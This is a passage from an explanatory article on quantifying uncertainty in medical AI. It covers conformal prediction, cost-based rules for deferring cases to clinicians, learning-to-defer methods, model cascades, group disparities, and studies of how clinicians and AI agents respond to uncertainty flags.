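With 99 calibration questions and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For the man with pain on urination, chlamydia had a probability of 0.83 and the next option 0.11, so the set contains only chlamydia. If the probabilities for another patient are 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, the set contains three diagnoses.

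The guarantee is that

$$P\bigl(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions, then by symmetry its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer.

This guarantee still holds for an overconfident model, but the sets get larger. In the PubMedQA test, Qwen's samples were nearly unanimous and wrong on almost half the questions, so the right answer's share of the samples was often close to zero. A 90% set built from those shares would almost certainly have to include yes, no and maybe for every question, which would give perfect coverage but no useful information. Hossain and colleagues cite evidence that conformal prediction is less sensitive than raw probabilities to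 a temperature setting that makes a model look too confident.

The 90% is an average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for some groups of patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have typical symptoms and 100 have unusual ones. If the sets include the right diagnosis for 95% of the typical patients and 45% of the unusual ones, they include it for 900 patients overall, which is the promised 90%, but miss it for 55 of the 100 patients with unusual symptoms.

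A set with one diagnosis is easy to misread in the same way. If the system returns all four options for 400 of 1,000 questions, those sets always include the correct answer. The other 600 sets could each contain one diagnosis and be right only 83% of the time, and the system would still meet its overall 90% guarantee. A clinician who sees only "chlamydia" and assumes a 90% chance that it is correct would overestimate that chance.

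The average is also taken over different random draws of calibration questions. With 99 questions, the true coverage for a particular threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so one hospital might get 86% and another 93%. With 999 questions, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

A developer can set a separate threshold for each group, such as children or patients with kidney disease, so that the coverage guarantee holds on average within each group. Each group then needs its own calibration cases. At 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine cases has no valid threshold, so the prediction set must include every option. Grouping can't extend the guarantee to an individual patient, because nobody has a collection of calibration cases identical to that patient's.

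The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ systematically from the calibration cases. It also requires the right answer to be among the options. On the altered questions in *When Confidence Fails*, a set drawn from the remaining diagnoses and treatments would never have contained the right answer, whatever coverage the developer chose.

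## Choosing which cases go to a clinician

A well-calibrated confidence score gives the chance that an answer is wrong, but a hospital still has to decide how high that chance must be to justify a clinician's time. The decision depends on the cost of a review, the harm an error could cause and how often the clinician would also be wrong.

### The cost rule

For a case $x$, let $e(x)$ be the chance that the model is wrong and $h(x)$ the chance that the clinician would be wrong. An error costs $L$ and a review costs $r$. Accepting the model's answer has an expected cost of $e(x)L$, while sending the case to the clinician has an expected cost of $r + h(x)L$. The system should therefore accept the answer when

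$$e(x)\,L < r + h(x)\,L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad e(x) < \frac{r}{L} + h(x).$$

Suppose a review has a loss of 1, an error has a loss of 20, and the clinician errs on 5% of cases. Review then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2. Accepting the model's answer has the same expected loss when its chance of error is 10%, so the system should accept answers with a confidence above 90% and send the rest to the clinician.

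This is a version of Chow's rule, which Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its basic form, declining to answer has the same fixed cost in every case. If the clinician never erred, the threshold in the example would be a 5% chance of error. A hospital that used 5% despite the clinician's errors would review answers with a 7% chance of error, at an expected cost of 2 per case, when accepting them would have an expected cost of 1.4. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for the reviewer's errors by defining the cost of deferral as $\alpha$ times the expert's error plus a fixed cost $\beta$. Setting $\alpha = L$ and $\beta = r$ gives the rule above.

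The clinician's error rate should come from the kind of cases the system would defer. A dermatologist might misjudge 5% of all rashes but 15% of those the model finds difficult. For the difficult ones, the threshold rises to 5% + 15% = 20%, and the system should keep some answers it would otherwise defer.

The rule fails if the confidence is wrong. An answer with a stated confidence of 95% seems to have an expected cost of 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the system accepts it. If such answers are right only 75% of the time, their expected cost is 5, while the expected cost of review is 2. In the chest-pain example, the clinic would accept the 60 answers with a stated confidence of 95%, of which 15 are wrong, and review the other 40. The total cost would be 380: 300 for the model's errors, 40 for the reviews and 40 for the clinician's two expected errors. Reviewing all 100 cases would cost 200. With the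 corrected confidences of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, no answer reaches 90%, so the clinic would see that the model should not answer any of these questions alone.

A missed disease and a false alarm seldom do equal harm, so a yes-or-no prediction may need two thresholds. Suppose a missed lung clot counts as 50 units of harm, an unnecessary treatment as 5 and a review as 2 on average. The system should rule out a clot without review when the risk is below 2/50, or 4%. It should treat without review when the risk is above 60%, because the chance of no clot is then below 2/5, or 40%. Clinicians would review everyone in between. A rule that defers the patients closest to a 50% risk would send a patient with a 70% risk to review before one with a 10% risk, although only the second needs it.

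Sometimes a case lacks a test result, and a clinician reviewing it would only order the test. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of error, and the expected loss is 4 from accepting it and 2 from sending it for review. If a blood test adds a loss of 0.5 but cuts the chance of error to 4%, the expected loss falls to 1.3, so ordering the test is the best choice. If the test only cut the chance of error to 15%, the expected loss would be 3.5, and the case should go to the clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests language models with these three options on synthetic cases. It warns that needless deferral can delay care and add to clinicians' workload, and that asking for more information can prolong the process without improving the decision. It does not count deferral as a correct answer, because no clinically validated labels show when deferral is appropriate.

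### The entropy gate

Hossain and colleagues' MedBayes-Lite applies its threshold to the entropy-based score described earlier, $C = 1 - H/\log K$, rather than to the probability of the top answer.

With four options, suppose the top answer has a probability of 0.90 and the others have 0.033 each. The entropy is 0.435 and $\log 4$ is 1.386, so $C = 1 - 0.435/1.386 = 0.69$. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore defer this case even though its top answer has a 90% probability. Someone who reads 0.7 as "70% confident" would expect far fewer deferrals than the clinic would get.

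The gate also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. An answer at 0.86 with the other 0.14 on a single alternative has a $C$ of 0.71, so it passes, although it is more likely to be wrong than the answer at 0.90. If both errors would do equal harm, the cost rule would never accept the riskier answer and defer the safer one.

The same cut-off also means something different when the number of options changes. The next table shows how probable the top answer must be for $C$ to reach 0.7 when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other options.

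| Number of options | Top probability needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 94.7% |
| 3 | 92.1% |
| 4 | 90.6% |
| 363 | 78.8% |

With 363 possible diagnoses, as in the outpatient data described earlier, the gate can let through dangerously uncertain answers. If a model gives two diagnoses 50% each and rules out the other 361, $C$ is 0.88 and the answer passes easily, even though choosing between the two is a coin toss. Entropy is reasonable for ranking cases within one task, but the developer has to choose the cut-off using data from that task. A threshold on the corrected probability of the top answer is easier to explain and fits the cost rule directly.

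### Setting a threshold from reviewer capacity

Many hospitals cannot quantify the harm from an error, but they know how many cases their staff can review. Suppose a model sorts 400 referral letters a day and gets 40 wrong. A clinician who has four hours a day for reviews and spends four minutes on each letter can review 60. The other 340 letters are handled by the model without review, so its coverage is 85%.

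The developer sorts a set of labelled letters by confidence, finds the confidence that separates the top 85% from the rest, and uses it as the threshold. The risk-coverage curve then shows how many errors to expect among the accepted letters. The results might look like this:

| Deferred per day | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Abstention recall | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.0% | 0% | 40 |
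| 20 | 95% | 92.1% | 25% | 30 |
| 60 | 85% | 94.1% | 50% | 20 |
| 120 | 70% | 95.7% | 70% | 12 |

The hospital should report coverage, selective accuracy and abstention recall together, because each one alone can mislead. Selective accuracy is 94.1% even though half of the model's errors go unreviewed. Abstention recall can reach 100% if the clinician reviews every letter. If the clinician errs on three of the 60 deferred letters, the whole system makes 23 errors a day, compared with 40 for the model alone.

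The table can also show whether the hospital has enough reviewers. Going from 60 to 120 reviews would catch eight more model errors, so about 13% of the additional letters are wrong, which is above the 10% threshold from the cost rule. The extra reviews would cost 60, plus another 60 for the clinician's three expected errors, and would prevent errors costing 160. The hospital would therefore gain from a second reviewer. The average error rate among accepted letters is already below 10%, but the decision depends on the rate among the next cases in line for review.

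With a fixed threshold, the number of deferred cases varies from day to day. If each letter independently has a 15% chance of deferral, more than 74 of the 400 will need review on about one day in 40. Real variation is probably larger, because an outbreak, for example, can bring in many unusual patients at once. The hospital needs some spare capacity or a rule for handling letters that nobody has time to read. Accepting the model's answer after a delay would be the worst outcome, since the patient would have waited without getting a clinician's review.

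Ranking each day's cases and deferring the lowest-ranked 15% keeps the workload constant. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, used this approach to compare methods on chest X-rays at exactly equal coverage. It suits a batch of routine letters, but emergency patients cannot wait until the day's list is complete. It also defers 15% of cases every day, regardless of how many are hard.

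*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a study of models that recommend anti-seizure drugs, illustrates the trade-off between coverage and accuracy with a curve drawn afterwards, using thresholds from held-out data. The paper distinguishes this curve from a rule that a clinic can use. A clinic would have to fix the threshold before use, check it as the patient mix changes and specify what happens to deferred cases. The study measured agreement with the treating physician's prescription, which may reflect which drugs were available and affordable. Setting a threshold with these labels would count a better recommendation as an error whenever the physician prescribed something else.

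### Learning where the clinician is strong

A confidence threshold is based on the model's weaknesses but not the doctor's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The model should defer more often on diseases that the doctor knows well.

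Their approach, learning to defer, trains the model and the deferral rule on the errors of the whole system. For each training case $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. The training loss is

$$\sum_i \Bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell_i^{\text{model}} + s_i\bigl(\ell_i^{\text{clinician}} + \gamma\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\ell_i^{\text{model}}$ and $\ell_i^{\text{clinician}}$ measure how wrong each one is on the case and $\gamma$ is the cost of a review. If the clinician's loss is the same on every case, the formula reduces to learning with Chow's fixed cost.

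Madras and colleagues tested the method on health insurance records, predicting whether patients had other serious illnesses. They simulated the clinician with a second model that had access to each patient's main condition, and flipped 30% of its predictions for men to make it unreliable for them. The system learned to defer more women and fewer men than one trained with a fixed penalty for deferring. The simulated clinician was less accurate overall than the system's own model, but the best combination of the two outperformed either alone.

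Mozannar and Sontag found a simpler way to train such a system. They add one output, "defer", to a classifier's usual $K$ labels, so that softmax produces $K+1$ probabilities. If $q_y$ is the probability of the correct label, $q_\perp$ the probability of "defer" and $m$ the expert's answer, the loss for a case is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\log q_\perp.$$

Training always raises the probability of the correct label, and also raises the probability of "defer" when the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, "defer" gets the highest output exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the most likely label. If that label is 70% likely to be right and the expert is 90% likely, the label's output is 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 and the output for "defer" is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the system defers. If the expert is only 60% likely to be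 right, the outputs are 0.44 and 0.38, and the system answers.

A developer could also train one model for the diagnosis and another to predict when the expert is right, then compare their confidences. Training both tasks together can be better when the classifier is too simple to learn every kind of case, because the classifier can concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. On chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a radiologist who was always right about images with a support device, such as a chest tube, and right about 70% of the others. Compared with separate models, joint training raised the best AUROC of the combined system by 0.016 to 0.043 across five findings. When the simulated radiologist was right 70% of the time on all images, the gain was only 0.003 to 0.010. Joint training is therefore most useful when a clinician's skill varies a lot between cases.

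The method also requires data that many hospitals lack. Each training case needs the clinician's own decision and a separate reference answer, such as a biopsy result. If the clinician's own diagnosis is used as the reference answer, the clinician will appear to be right every time, and the system will learn to defer every case.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learning to defer on real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. Up to ten radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, with and without help from an AI model. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the labels, the radiologists alone on 91.9% and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer scored 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

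The researchers then added a third option, deferring the case and showing the radiologist the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system deferred 38% of the cases. The result held on two larger datasets, with accuracies of 98.8% and 96.9%. For those datasets, however, the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the effect of its help.

A gain of five percentage points would be very valuable, but this one needs replication. One of the best versions received the name of the finding but not the image or the AI's output, so it could only choose one of the three kinds of reader for each finding. For that to gain five points, the best reader would have to differ greatly between findings, and it is unclear why choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist then brought no gain. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning to defer overfitted the small dataset. They also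 pooled the radiologists' readings into one imaginary expert, whereas a clinic would send each case to a particular radiologist with their own strengths.

### Sending guidance along with the case

A clinician can receive a deferred case with no explanation, or with the model's tentative answer and its reasons. Strong and colleagues built a system that does the latter, an approach they call guided deferral. A language model reads a spinal MRI report and writes the probability of a disorder, the main reason it might be present and the main reason it might be absent. A small classifier trained on the language model's internal numbers gives a second probability.

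Averaging the classifier's probability with the probability the model wrote gave the most accurate answers, but the classifier's probability was better than the written one for choosing which cases to defer. The system uses a fairly small open-weight model that needs about 6 GB of graphics memory, so a hospital can run it without sending reports to an outside company. The researchers trained it on explanations written by a larger model, after discarding those that contradicted the experts' labels.

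A pilot then tested the guidance with 20 biomedical researchers who were not specialists in spinal disorders. They judged the 30 of 540 test cases on which the system was least certain, giving their own answer to each case before seeing the model's. If the two answers agreed, they moved on; otherwise, they read the guidance and could change their answer.

All 20 participants became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they did not simply follow it. This is encouraging because the model's predictions on these cases were very uncertain and could easily have misled them.

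The pilot does not show whether the written reasons helped, because it had no group that was told only that the model disagreed. That message alone might have prompted the same second look, since each question had a yes-or-no answer and any disagreement meant that either the participant or the model was wrong. Guidance also could not correct errors that the participant and the model shared, because participants who agreed with the model moved on without seeing the guidance. Specialists would probably make fewer mistakes, which would leave less room for improvement.

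### From a small model to a larger one to a person

A larger model can check some of the cases before a clinician has to. In a cascade, a small model answers first, a larger and more expensive model takes the cases the small one is unsure about, and a person receives those that remain uncertain. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this design with Llama models of one billion and eight billion parameters.

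After the small model answers, the software prompts one of the two models to judge whether the answer is correct and compares the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". This check takes little compute even with the larger model, because the model doesn't write out its reasoning. A Bayesian form of Platt scaling, fitted on 100 cases, converts the result into a confidence and an estimate of how uncertain that confidence is. The system accepts the small model's answer if the confidence is high and its uncertainty is low. If the confidence is low, the larger model answers. If the uncertainty at either stage is too high, the case goes to a person.

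The system's thresholds are chosen to minimise

$$P(\text{error on an accepted case}) + \lambda_c\,E[\text{computing cost}] + \lambda_a\,P(\text{deferral to a person}).$$

Fanconi and van der Schaar set $\lambda_a$ to 0.1, which penalizes ten deferrals as much as one error. If computing were free, the best policy would be to accept answers with less than a 10% chance of error, the same threshold as in the worked example.

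However, their decision rule does not quite follow this logic, because it limits the uncertainty about the larger model's confidence but sets no minimum for the confidence itself. An answer with a 40% chance of being right could therefore pass if the uncertainty about that figure were low, although under the cost rule it would go to a person. A clinical cascade should apply the cost rule at its last automated stage too.

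The cascade was more cost-effective than the larger model alone on easy school science questions, but not clearly so on medical ones. Fanconi and van der Schaar compared its gain in accuracy per unit of computing cost with the gain from replacing the small model with the larger one on every question. When the larger model did the check, the cascade's gain per unit of cost was 118% higher on the science questions, 6% higher on MedQA and 4% lower on MedMCQA. Both medical results had standard errors of more than 9 points. Averaging five MC dropout passes of the check also showed no clear benefit, with results of −7% on MedQA and +3% on MedMCQA.

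The system can also adjust its thresholds during use, but it receives the correct answer only for cases it sends to a person. In a simulation with 1,000 questions per dataset, the cascade had a lower total cost than either model alone on MedMCQA, but the gain on MedQA was unclear. A clinical version could not use confidently wrong answers to adjust its thresholds, because those answers would never reach a person.

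*L2D-Clinical* (2026) describes a learning-to-defer method that decides when a BERT classifier should pass a clinical text to a large language model from the GPT-5 family. The method needs labelled cases for training, and the two test sets contained only 500 and 279 texts. On the task with MIMIC records, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 produced the reference labels, so a related GPT model may have scored higher than it would have against physicians' labels. Agreement between related models is weak evidence that the large language model can take over a clinician's review.

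### Unequal benefits for patient groups

Deferring uncertain cases can raise average accuracy while leaving some patients worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that deferral widened accuracy gaps between groups on five datasets of photographs, texts and chest X-rays. The pattern was similar whether confidence came from a single pass or from MC dropout.

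The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may not have been diagnosed yet. As the model deferred more cases, its average accuracy rose, but accuracy in the worst-served group rose slightly at some deferral rates and fell at others. In a test of BERT on pairs of sentences, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

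This happens because the worst-served groups have many confident errors. Jones and colleagues analyse this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. A coin toss has a confidence of zero. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the group with an average margin of 1, the model is right 84% of the time. If the system accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 1, accuracy in that group rises to 96%. In the group with an average margin of −0.2, accuracy falls from 42% to 35%, because the threshold removes 73% of the right answers but only 63% of the wrong ones.

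Sending some cases to a less biased reviewer can make the whole system more biased than the model alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with a system that flags offensive posts. The rate of wrongly flagged posts was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other posts when the model decided alone, and 3 points higher when a simulated expert did. When the system assigned each post to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap grew to 45 points. A hospital therefore has to measure errors for the model and clinicians working together, not just for each separately.

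Jones and colleagues partly solved this problem by training the model to reduce its loss on the worst-served group, which made accuracy similar across groups before any deferral. Deferring uncertain cases then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires group labels during training, and a hospital may not know in advance that it needs to distinguish patients with chest tubes from those without. At a minimum, the hospital should report coverage, selective accuracy and abstention recall separately for each group it can identify. Coverage matters even when accuracy is similar, because patients in a group with more deferrals may wait longer for results.

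### Errors that pass every threshold

No threshold can separate an error from right answers that have the same confidence. In the chest-pain example, 15 of the 32 errors have the model's highest confidence, along with 45 right answers. To catch those 15, a clinician would have to review all 60. Hossain and colleagues' results include a more extreme case. On MedQA-USMLE, their full system with BioBERT deferred nearly every error at a cut-off of 0.7, but it accepted only 0.2% of the questions. Of the accepted answers, 14% were right, which is worse than random guessing.

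A hospital can limit the harm by requiring a clinician to review certain cases whatever the model's confidence, such as every insulin dose or every head injury in a patient who takes blood thinners. The cost rule supports this when an error is very harmful. If an error costs 1,000 instead of 20 and the clinician errs on 1% of cases, the rule sends a case to the clinician when the model's chance of error is above 1.1%. Proving that a model stays below that threshold would take thousands of labelled cases.

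Randomly checking accepted cases can reveal remaining errors. In the referral example, the system accepts 340 letters a day, of which 20 are wrong. If a clinician reads 17 of the accepted letters each day, chosen at random, they will find about one error and miss the other 19. After 30 days, the hospital can use the 510 checked letters to estimate the error rate among accepted letters to within about two percentage points.

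## How clinicians and AI agents respond to an uncertainty flag

The deferral rule depends on how often the clinician would be wrong, which can change with what the screen shows. Designers must decide whether to show the model's answer on a deferred case, whether to express uncertainty as a number or a flag, and whether to add a reason. Most experiments on these choices have used lay volunteers or AI agents, and the few with clinicians used simulated tasks.

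### Hiding or showing the model's answer

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 online volunteers wildlife-camera photographs that a model had deferred and asked whether each contained an animal. Each volunteer judged 80 photographs, 20 with each of four messages. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the researchers' reported averages.

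| Message shown with the photograph | Volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's answer | about 56.4% |
| Both | about 58.9% |

Telling volunteers that the model had deferred raised their accuracy, perhaps because they looked harder at photographs they knew to be difficult. Showing them the model's answer lowered their accuracy overall. It raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on those the model had misclassified. Volunteers already agreed with most of the model's correct answers, so seeing those answers could help less.

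The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. If it were right on a share $a$ of the deferred cases, showing its answer would change accuracy by

$$5.1a - 8.7(1-a)$$

percentage points, which is zero when $a$ is 0.63. The model was right on about 58% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing its answers would still have done slight harm. The volunteers may also have trusted it too much, because it was right on nine of their ten practice examples.

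The break-even point will differ in medicine, but a hospital can estimate its own from a pilot. Showing the answer makes more sense when the model is much better than the reviewer. In a skin-cancer experiment, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants were right on 53% of cases before seeing an AI's advice and 67% after. The AI was right on 80%, so they would have done better by always following it.

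A third option is to ask for the clinician's answer before revealing the model's, as Strong and colleagues did in their pilot with spinal MRI reports. This takes longer, but it shows whether the advice changed the clinician's mind. Campagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies and found up to 81% agreement with the AI. Agreement does not measure the AI's influence, because a clinician might have given the same answer without it.

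### A flag for an AI agent

An uncertainty flag may also go to another AI system. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), mainly at the university hospital in Aachen, trained a vision transformer on 137,593 chest X-rays. The model outputs a probability for each of eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid beside the left lung. A single pass with dropout off gives the prediction, and the standard deviation across 30 passes with dropout on gives the uncertainty.

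The researchers first trained ten versions of the model on between 0.1% and 100% of the training data. Predictions varied less across dropout passes in the versions trained on more data, contrary to what Osband and colleagues' theoretical objection might suggest. In every version, this variation rose again once the model began to overfit, even when its predictions stayed close to 0 or 1. The versions trained on more X-rays also went through more training updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data.

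Ranking predictions by their distance from 50% detected the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the dropout uncertainty raised the AUROC to 0.77. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.014 to 0.033).

The researchers then drew 500 test cases containing 4,000 findings and gave them to an agent built on GPT-5.1. For each finding, the agent could commit to the X-ray model's prediction or escalate, for example by ordering a CT scan or a second reading by a radiologist. In a 2 × 2 design, the agent received either the predictions alone or the predictions with the dropout uncertainty. This information came either as raw numbers or as a flag that marked each finding "elevated risk" or "normal". A logistic regression fitted on separate X-rays produced the flag.

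The agent escalated 63% of the model's errors when it saw raw numbers that included the dropout uncertainty, and 79% when it saw a flag made from the same information. A flag made from the predictions alone also raised the share, by 11 percentage points, so much of the benefit came from the format and did not require dropout.

The difference was largest on the findings that Hauke and colleagues call unreliable, those with above-median dropout uncertainty. The agent committed to a wrong call on 8.5% of these findings when it was given raw numbers and on 2.7% when it was given the flag. Both figures come from versions that included the dropout data, so they do not measure what dropout added.

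The flag also made the agent escalate more of the unreliable findings, 84% instead of 66%. Out of 1,000 such findings, the agent accepted 340 with raw numbers, and 85 of those were wrong. With the flag, it accepted 160, and 27 were wrong. Escalating 180 of the 340 at random would have left about 40 errors. More than three quarters of the reduction in errors could therefore have come from escalating more findings, and the rest from choosing them better. The agent made about three additional escalations for each additional error caught.

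The agent missed 37% of the model's errors overall with raw numbers and 21% with the flag. These shares imply that, in either format, it also committed to a wrong call on roughly 5% of the findings with low dropout uncertainty. With the flag, about two thirds of the missed errors were therefore in the half of findings that looked reliable. Some of these errors may be disputable, because the labels counted borderline findings as positive.

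The agent followed the flag so closely that it detected errors about as well as the logistic regression. A line of code that escalated every flagged finding would probably have done equally well. Hauke and colleagues recommend that the specialist model do the numerical reasoning and pass on a simple decision. This is sensible advice for connecting two pieces of software, but no clinicians took part, so it is unknown whether it suits physicians. Nobody carried out the scans and second readings the agent ordered, so the experiment does not show how many would have led to the right diagnosis.

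### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A system can also display how often it has been right. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of this with 272 American adults recruited online. Given details such as a person's age, education and occupation, participants judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They made ten practice decisions and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they were right. The task was not medical, and none of the participants took part as a clinician.

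One group worked alone, and the other four saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, with different information about its reliability. For the "similar people" group, the researchers trained a decision tree to sort people by how likely the AI was to be wrong about them, then showed the AI's accuracy for each person's category. The table gives the odds of following the AI relative to the group that saw only its prediction, adjusted for age and practice score.

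| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following confident errors | Odds of following doubtful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and "80% accurate" | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

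Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. The overall figure of 80% was the same for every case, so it could not help anyone decide which predictions to reject. Someone who was right 78% of the time alone could use the figure to justify always following the AI, but their accuracy would rise to only 80%. The estimates suggest the figure made people somewhat more willing to follow both good and bad advice, though the increases for bad advice were not statistically significant.

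The AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people both varied from case to case. Participants were more likely to reject a wrong prediction when either was low and more likely to accept one when either was high, which is the danger of overconfidence. The researchers had chosen the cases so that both signals were misleadingly high for half of the AI's errors.

The same four researchers and a new co-author later presented these results to physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026). They argue that showing accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support this if the comparison is with showing the prediction alone, because adding this information nearly doubled the odds that people would follow such errors. It did less harm than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically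 significant. Overall, the confidence score did at least as well as accuracy on similar cases.

Showing clinicians a model's accuracy on similar cases is still worth testing in hospitals. A radiologist might find "right on 31 of 40 similar scans" easier to judge than a probability. But the hospital would have to define "similar", and an unusual patient might have few true matches. Participants in the experiment also received immediate feedback, whereas a physician may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

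Other experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), the AI's predictions greatly improved people's accuracy, and showing its uncertainty added a smaller gain that was barely significant. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which overstating an AI's confidence made people more accurate. That can happen when people reject too much good advice, but overstating confidence is risky because it would also make them trust the AI's mistakes.

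### Showing uncertainty to pharmacists and physicians

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a randomised trial, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to check whether the pills in a photograph of a filled bottle matched a reference image. A convolutional network identified the pills using 50 Monte Carlo dropout passes. Fifteen pharmacists saw only whether the pills' colour, shape and markings matched, and the other 15 also saw a histogram of the predicted probabilities. Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without.

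The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision. "Without AI" gives their accuracy on other bottles of the same kind.

| Bottle and AI advice | Without AI | AI advice | AI advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pills, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
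| Right pills, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists with the histogram caught more of the misfilled bottles that the AI had flagged, and they decided faster than those who saw only the AI's advice. But they also rejected more correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower. The histogram seems to have made them more cautious even when the AI was right.

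Lester and colleagues have very little evidence for their conclusion that showing uncertainty protects pharmacists against bad advice to accept the wrong pills. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, so the rates of 83.3% and 76.7% correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

The more common situations show the trade-off better. Suppose a pharmacy fills 1,000 bottles a week, 15 of them wrongly, and the AI's advice is always right. At the rates in the table, pharmacists who saw the histogram would wrongly reject about 58 bottles a week and catch 14.4 of the 15 errors on average. Those who saw only the advice would wrongly reject about eight and catch 13.8. Fifty extra checks a week to catch less than one more error may be worthwhile for a dangerous drug, but probably not for a vitamin.

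Physicians did better with a simple visual warning in a newer randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into the advice for three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

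Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most direct evidence that a warning about a particular answer can help physicians. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Half of the cases contained bad advice, so the warnings had more chances to help than they would with a usually reliable system. The light could be green on a wrong answer if all three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

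We do not yet know whether clinicians can make good use of a 95% interval around a predicted risk. A randomised study listed by UCSF is designed to test this with written cases of chest pain and breathlessness. It will also test whether diagnosis improves when clinicians see how each new finding changes the risk.

### Adding a reason

An explanation can help a clinician find the model's mistake, but a convincing one can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared two kinds of explanation in non-medical tasks. People shown scores for how much each detail contributed to a prediction relied on wrong predictions and made no better decisions than people working alone. Similar examples reduced this reliance, and people who saw them with the AI's predictions outperformed people working alone. Unlike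 a score, which describes only how the model reached its answer, an example gives the user something to compare with the case.

A study of skin diseases in *Nature Medicine* had nearly 800 participants, ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes the four displays the study compared: confidence alone, similar images, heat maps of the important parts of the image, and plain-language explanations from a language model. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, fluent explanations could leave users convinced of a wrong diagnosis, though this effect was much weaker in people with clinical training.

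A designer could let clinicians open an explanation after they form their own view. For a deferred chest X-ray, the first screen might show only the image and the patient's history, and the next might show similar X-rays with confirmed diagnoses.

### Automation bias

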